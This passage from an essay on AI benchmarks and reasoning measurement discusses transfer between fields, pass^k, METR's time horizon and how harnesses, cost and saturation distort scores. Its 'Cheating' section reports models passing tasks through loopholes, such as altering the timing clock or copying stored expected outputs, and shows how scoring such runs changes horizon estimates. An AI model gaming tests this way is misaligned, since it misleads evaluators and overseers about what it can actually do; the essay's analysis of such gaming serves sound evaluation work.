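This is only moderate evidence against a shared ability, because 206 tasks in 11 fields is only about 19 per field. A model that would succeed 20% of the time in the long run could easily solve from one to seven of 19 tasks. Safety classifiers, which block requests they identify as dangerous, also cause some of the differences by lowering some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. But models from the same company sometimes had similar strengths and weaknesses, which would be less likely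 if the differences were all due to chance.

### Two other explanations

Developers may simply train their models in all four fields. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, from a "contingent" one, in which developers have to work on each ability separately and do so because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch treats Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, although they might buy such data even if training in one field greatly improved performance in others.

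Larger models may also improve at everything. A model with more weights, trained on more text, can store more knowledge of both law and programming. Its scores in both fields would then rise together even if skill in one did not improve the other. In that case, making a model better at programming without making it larger would not improve its legal work.

The four fields probably draw on a mixture of shared and separate abilities. Training in mathematics can improve programming, and training on one set of coding tasks can improve performance on others, so the abilities are not completely separate. But the experiments have mostly measured transfer between technical subjects with checkable answers, so they give much weaker evidence that a gain in coding will improve legal advice or the choice of a research question.

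### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could distinguish between the explanations by making several copies of one model and giving each the same amount of reinforcement learning in a single field. The developer would then test every copy on new tasks in all four fields. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it accounts for most of the gains.

| Explanation | Score in the practised field | Scores in the other three fields |
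|---|---|---|
| Shared ability | Rises | Rise substantially |
| Separate training in each field | Rises | Hardly change |
| Larger models | Hardly changes | Hardly change |

Repeating the experiment with a larger model would show how much size alone contributes. The copies should start from a model that already follows instructions, so that learning a test's format isn't mistaken for transfer. One copy should receive random rewards, because those alone raised Qwen2.5's score on a familiar maths benchmark. To test whether missing knowledge limits performance, the developer could give each task with and without the specialist facts it requires.

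A second design is closer to how companies train their flagship models. The developer trains one copy in all four fields and another in every field except law, using the same total amount of computation for each. Suppose the original model passes 20% of legal tasks, the first copy passes 50% and the second passes 41%. The second copy gained 21 points without any training in law, which is 70% of the first copy's 30-point gain. If the second copy had stayed near 20%, almost all of the first copy's gain would have depended on training in law.

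Outsiders cannot run either experiment on the flagship models. They could run a test that Epoch AI suggests, which is to find an unusual benchmark that models have not trained on and see whether scores on it follow the general factor. Again, it is hard to know what is unusual for a particular model.

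## How reasoning gains are measured, and what distorts the measures

An experiment like that needs a measure that rises when a model reasons better and not otherwise. No existing measure does this perfectly. A score can also rise because the model has a better harness or a larger budget, or because it has found the answer key. The size of the rise also depends on the scoring scale.

### Answers and proofs

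A test that checks only final answers can give full marks for faulty reasoning. Suppose a model is asked how many regions a circle is divided into when five points on it are all joined to each other by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same spot inside the circle. Two points give 2 regions, three give 4 and four give 8, so the model might conclude that each new point doubles the number and answer "16". That answer is correct, but the rule is false, because six points give 31 regions. Anyone who asked the model to prove the rule would find a mistake in the proof.

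*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Experts graded each written solution out of 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points. Every other model earned less than 5%, including DeepSeek's R1, which had scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. The models often skipped a necessary step or generalised from a few small cases, as in the circle example, and then presented the result as proven.

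The gap between 79.8% on AIME and under 5% on the olympiad overstates the difference between answering and proving. The olympiad is a harder contest, which American students qualify for partly through AIME, and contamination may have raised scores on the older AIME problems. Grading the full working behind R1's correct AIME answers would have been a better comparison.

Models soon improved. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, with proofs written in ordinary language. In November DeepSeek reported a similar result for DeepSeekMath-V2, which it had trained using a second model to grade proofs. The earlier failures were therefore probably due largely to training that rewarded only final answers.

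Proofs are still a stricter test than answers, but they are harder to grade because someone has to read each one. When Petrov and colleagues used models as graders, the scores were far too high. Even when a program checks a formal proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

### Success on every attempt

A company that uses an agent every day needs to know how often it will fail. The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k requires only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

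pass^k = pᵏ

A model that succeeds 90% of the time on one attempt has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. Its pass@8 is above 99.99%, so the same model can look unreliable or nearly perfect depending on which figure a developer reports.

For each task, researchers estimate pass^k from n attempts with c successes as C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes. They then average the estimates over the tasks. If a model succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts at a task, its estimated pass^2 on that task is 36/45, or 80%.

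The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging, because success rates differ between tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, and applying the formula to that average would give a pass^8 of 0.4%. The correct figure is about 33%, because the model succeeds on all eight attempts at the tasks in the first third.

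According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet benchmark correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would mean 91% accuracy on a single attempt (0.91⁵ is about 0.625). If Astra always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong, its accuracy on a single attempt would also be 62.5%. The difference matters to a customer because running the model again and comparing answers would expose most of its errors in the first case but none in the second.

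A model can also be consistent without reasoning well. It may apply a memorised wrong rule the same way every time, or pass every attempt by recalling a stored answer.

### METR's time horizon

Instead of counting right answers, METR estimates how long a task can be before a model becomes likely to fail, and measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. Before its update of November 2026, it worked like this:

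1. Contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people needed one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens.
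4. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct their scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length, and reads off the length at which the prediction is 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, the same S-shape that Epoch AI uses for its capability index:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(h/t)))

P(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, b, determines how much the predicted success rate falls each time the length doubles.

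If a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, up from 1 to 1 at four hours, so the task length has to be halved ln(4)/0.6 = 2.31 times. This divides the four hours by 2^2.31, or about 5.

| Task length | Predicted success |
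|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

Some real models have a flatter curve than the worked example. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's first published horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 11 compared with 5 in the example. At 80%, Opus 4.5 was no better than older models, so a reader who saw only the 50% figure would have overestimated how much more work people could safely give it.

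The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. The time horizon is therefore a better measure of multi-step work than a set of unrelated questions.

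### The update of 20 November 2026

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assesses abilities that could speed up AI research. The rest of its title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

METR updated its method by adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, including tasks that depend on judgement. This account comes from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

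On the first kind, models kept improving at an exponential rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 10-fold growth a year, compared with 8-fold for the four-month doubling on the original plot. Faisal's figures are less certain than METR's own earlier tables because they have passed through two publications.

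The results on judgement were weaker. In one task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and did not consider any of them useful. But the designs did improve. METR rated the best designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Both findings may be true, because a design could reach a borderline grade and still not be worth using.

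Designing a good evaluation is a task with no answer key, so someone who knows the field has to read each design and decide whether it would measure anything worth knowing. This means a study can include only a few designs. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. For the longer tasks, paying several skilled people to spend weeks on each one would be very expensive, but without their completion times the scale depends more on estimates.

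Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the experiment with the two unpublished NeurIPS papers, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. The experiment had found the same pattern.

### Criticisms of the time horizon

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which it says have followed a very similar trend to the 50% horizons. It does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no model could reach 99%.

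METR's explanation is reasonable, but it does not refute Marcus's point. In the worked example, the curve gives a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds. A company that needs 99% reliability on hour-long tasks therefore learns little from a four-hour horizon at 50%.

The tasks are also less messy than ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalise mistakes or require the agent to conserve a limited resource. METR also rated its tasks for such "messiness", and Witkin points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He thinks that should have been the headline result.

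METR agrees that agents did worse on messier tasks, but its original paper found that success was rising at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. If so, the plot would overstate what models can do at a given date without greatly overstating how fast they improve. Witkin's 30% figure comes from models released by early 2025, and the lower results on judgement in the latest update support his general point better.

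There were also only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that separated the leading models of the time, according to *How to game the METR plot*. Most were in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies train on heavily. On those 14 tasks alone, with a slope of 0.6, a model that went from seven successes to nine would nearly double its horizon. METR responded with a larger set of tasks in January 2026, but this doesn't change what companies train on, so part of the trend may reflect practice on the kinds of work that METR tests.

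The human times are uncertain too. Witkin calls the sample of people very small and biased towards METR's peers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much errors in these times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

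The doubling time holds up because an error that changes every task's time by the same factor cancels out. If everyone METR timed was twice as fast as a typical professional, every horizon is half as long as it should be, but a rise from one hour to eight is still three doublings. The one bias ErnestScribbler could not test is that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks. If they were twice as fast as the usual contractors on the eight-hour tasks only, those tasks should count as 16 hours, and the same year of progress would contain four doublings instead of three.

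### The gap between METR's tasks and real work

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents complete, without help, the tasks that its researchers give them.

| Human work required | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

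These figures can be roughly converted to METR's scale. If typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints on a logarithmic scale), a logistic curve through the October results gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, or about an eighteenth of a 40-hour working week.

Technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks, and forecasts built on them, are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he says that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is growing.

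Part of the gap comes from how the two organisations count time. METR defines a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer with no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. OpenAI's researchers know their projects well, so a job that takes one of them two hours might take a newcomer a day, and METR would count it as a one-day task. The agent may be closer to the newcomer, since it has to work out from the files what the researcher already knows.

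The growth rates also differ less than the levels. The same calculation for March gives a horizon of about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months, which is rapid but somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 to 4 months. This estimate requires extending the March curve below the shortest band, and Naam's comparison uses a different success rate and period, so the two results don't contradict each other. OpenAI's staff may also have started giving agents different work as the agents improved.

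Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's figure of a working week should not be taken to mean that a model can do a week of any particular job.

### Harnesses and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win, so recalling facts helps little. People can solve all of the games. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%.

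In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the software around it.

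An agent playing an unfamiliar game has to remember what it has tried. If its context fills up and the harness discards the fact that the blue tile opens the door, the agent has to discover it again. Better context management could therefore raise the score without making any single inference more accurate.

The higher score is a better guide to what a customer could achieve with OpenAI's software, while the foundation uses the lower one to compare models. Someone who compared the 0.5% from March with the 99.9% from September would credit the model with progress that came partly from the harness.

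Testing every model with the same harness can still be unfair, because the harness may suit some models better than others. METR tries to reduce this problem by choosing and adjusting a harness for each model on a small set of practice tasks. It then tests the model on a separate set, so that the adjustments can't be tailored to the tasks used to measure it.

Comparing new models with older ones is harder. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer available, and others would have needed substantial changes to the software that connects them to tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the change of tasks and software did not distort the trend much.

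### The cost of each attempt

More computation can raise a score without any change to the model, as it did when Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3-Codex's token limit on security tasks. A new model that uses more tokens than its predecessor by default may therefore appear to reason better when the extra tokens alone explain its higher score.

In OpenAI's comparison on Agents' Last Exam, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. If that estimate is right, extra spending can't explain Astra's lead. But cost depends on prices as well as computation, and OpenAI had just cut Astra's token prices by 20%.

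A similar comparison involves two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra. With both at their maximum setting, Sol scored within half a point of Astra on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost per task. At equal cost, Sol might well have scored higher, because Astra would have had to reason less.

METR has tried to build cost into the measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

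METR estimated that a 1% speedup takes a person 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast version. GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR calls the human figure very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a model.

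### Cheating

A model can also pass a test by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. If the task is to make a program run faster, the model might alter the clock that times it. If the expected output is stored on the same computer, the model might copy it. Stronger models are better at finding such loopholes, so they can make the problem worse.

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimate depends on how METR treats the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust, and the larger two far exceed the 16 hours that its tasks could measure reliably.

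An invented example shows how scoring alone can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in four and cheats in 12. The last column uses a slope of 0.6.

| Treatment of the 12 runs | Success rate | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | 3.2 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 79 hours |

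None of the three ways to score runs in which the model cheated is clearly right. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures is right only if the model could not have done the work honestly, and it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Leaving them out would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard, which would make the remaining tasks too easy. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the tasks again.

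Someone first has to notice the suspicious runs. METR searches the records for them by hand and with language models and keywords, and several people then review the runs it flags. A developer that reports its own scores has less reason to check thoroughly and may be less thorough.

### Saturation

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This requires tasks that the model fails. If it passes nearly every task, the data fit a horizon of 20 hours about as well as one of 200 hours.

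Claude Opus 4.6 was an early case. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, a model released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated.

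Marcus replies that models still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks if they must succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He is right that a stricter standard delays saturation, but it also shifts the measurement to shorter tasks, so it measures reliability more than how long a task a model can manage.

Harder tasks also delay saturation, but perhaps not for long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member doubted that colleagues could create enough similar software tasks to measure the best agents through the end of 2026. Agents had already built imperfect versions of programs, such as a web browser, that would take a person weeks or months. The November update extended the range, but it is harder to establish how long the new tasks take people.

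Saturation can also hide a gain, as it did when GPT-5.4 barely beat GPT-5.2 on GPQA Diamond. Almost identical scores on an old benchmark are weak evidence that two models reason equally well.

### A scale without equal intervals

Gregory Lewis pointed out in August 2026 that measures of AI ability have no equal-interval scale, a problem that even a flawless test would not fix. On a thermometer, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Finishing positions in a race are different, because the winner may be a minute ahead of the runner-up, who is only just ahead of third place. Benchmark scores reliably rank AI models, but nobody has shown that equal differences in score reflect equal differences in ability.

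The choice of scale affects whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down. Suppose a model's horizon is one hour in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, since the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but steady if measured in doublings. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither scale is a better measure of ability.

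METR has shown that an exponential curve fits its data from 2019 to early 2025, measured in hours of human work, much better than a straight line. An employer can use those hours to plan, whether or not an eight-hour task requires twice as much ability as a four-hour one.

Recent evidence suggests that difficulty for models does not rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's plot shows both as a tenfold gain.

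Equal gains in percentage points can also represent different amounts of improvement. A rise from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while a rise from 90% to 95% removes half of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the crowding of scores near 100%, but the distance between two models on it still depends on the assumed shape of the curve and the choice of benchmarks.

### A comparison that isolates reasoning

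To find out how much of a new model's gain comes from reasoning, researchers could run the new and old models on the same tasks in the same harness, each with thinking on and off. The figures here are invented.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30% | 45% |
| New | 42% | 65% |

With thinking on, the new model scores 20 points higher than the old one. It scores 12 points higher even with thinking off, perhaps because it has learned more facts or can do more in a single pass. The other 8 points come from its larger gain from thinking, which adds 23 points to the new model's score and 15 to the old one's.

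A percentage point doesn't represent the same improvement at every score, so the researchers should check that the result holds on another scale. In log-odds, the scale the logistic curve uses, thinking adds 0.65 to the old model's score and 0.94 to the new one's. Thinking still helps the new model more, so the conclusion doesn't depend on using percentage points.

Thinking uses more tokens, so the version without it should get the same amount of computation in another form. If an attempt with thinking takes ten times as much computation, researchers could give the other version ten attempts and take the most common answer. For tasks without a single answer to vote on, they could have the model choose among its own attempts. Any remaining advantage would come from how the model uses the computation, not how much it uses.

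Thinking also helps recall, so the tasks should come in versions that add dependent steps without requiring more facts. If thinking helps as much on two steps as on twenty, the gain may come mostly from better recall. If the gain grows with the number of steps, reasoning is the better explanation.

Detecting a small difference between two models takes many tasks. Suppose an old and a new model each attempt 100 tasks once and get different results on 20, with the new model succeeding on 14 of those and the old one on 6. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same proportions, the split would be 56 to 24, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Repeating each task several times would also show how consistent each model is, but it can't replace a wider range of tasks, because repeated runs of one task don't show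 how a model performs on others.

Reviewers should check runs for cheating without knowing which model produced them, and the researchers should decide in advance how to score any cheating found. Outsiders could already do all this with Claude Sonnet 5. Comparing the lowest and highest effort settings would probably understate what thinking contributes in Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because both models may still reason at the lowest setting.
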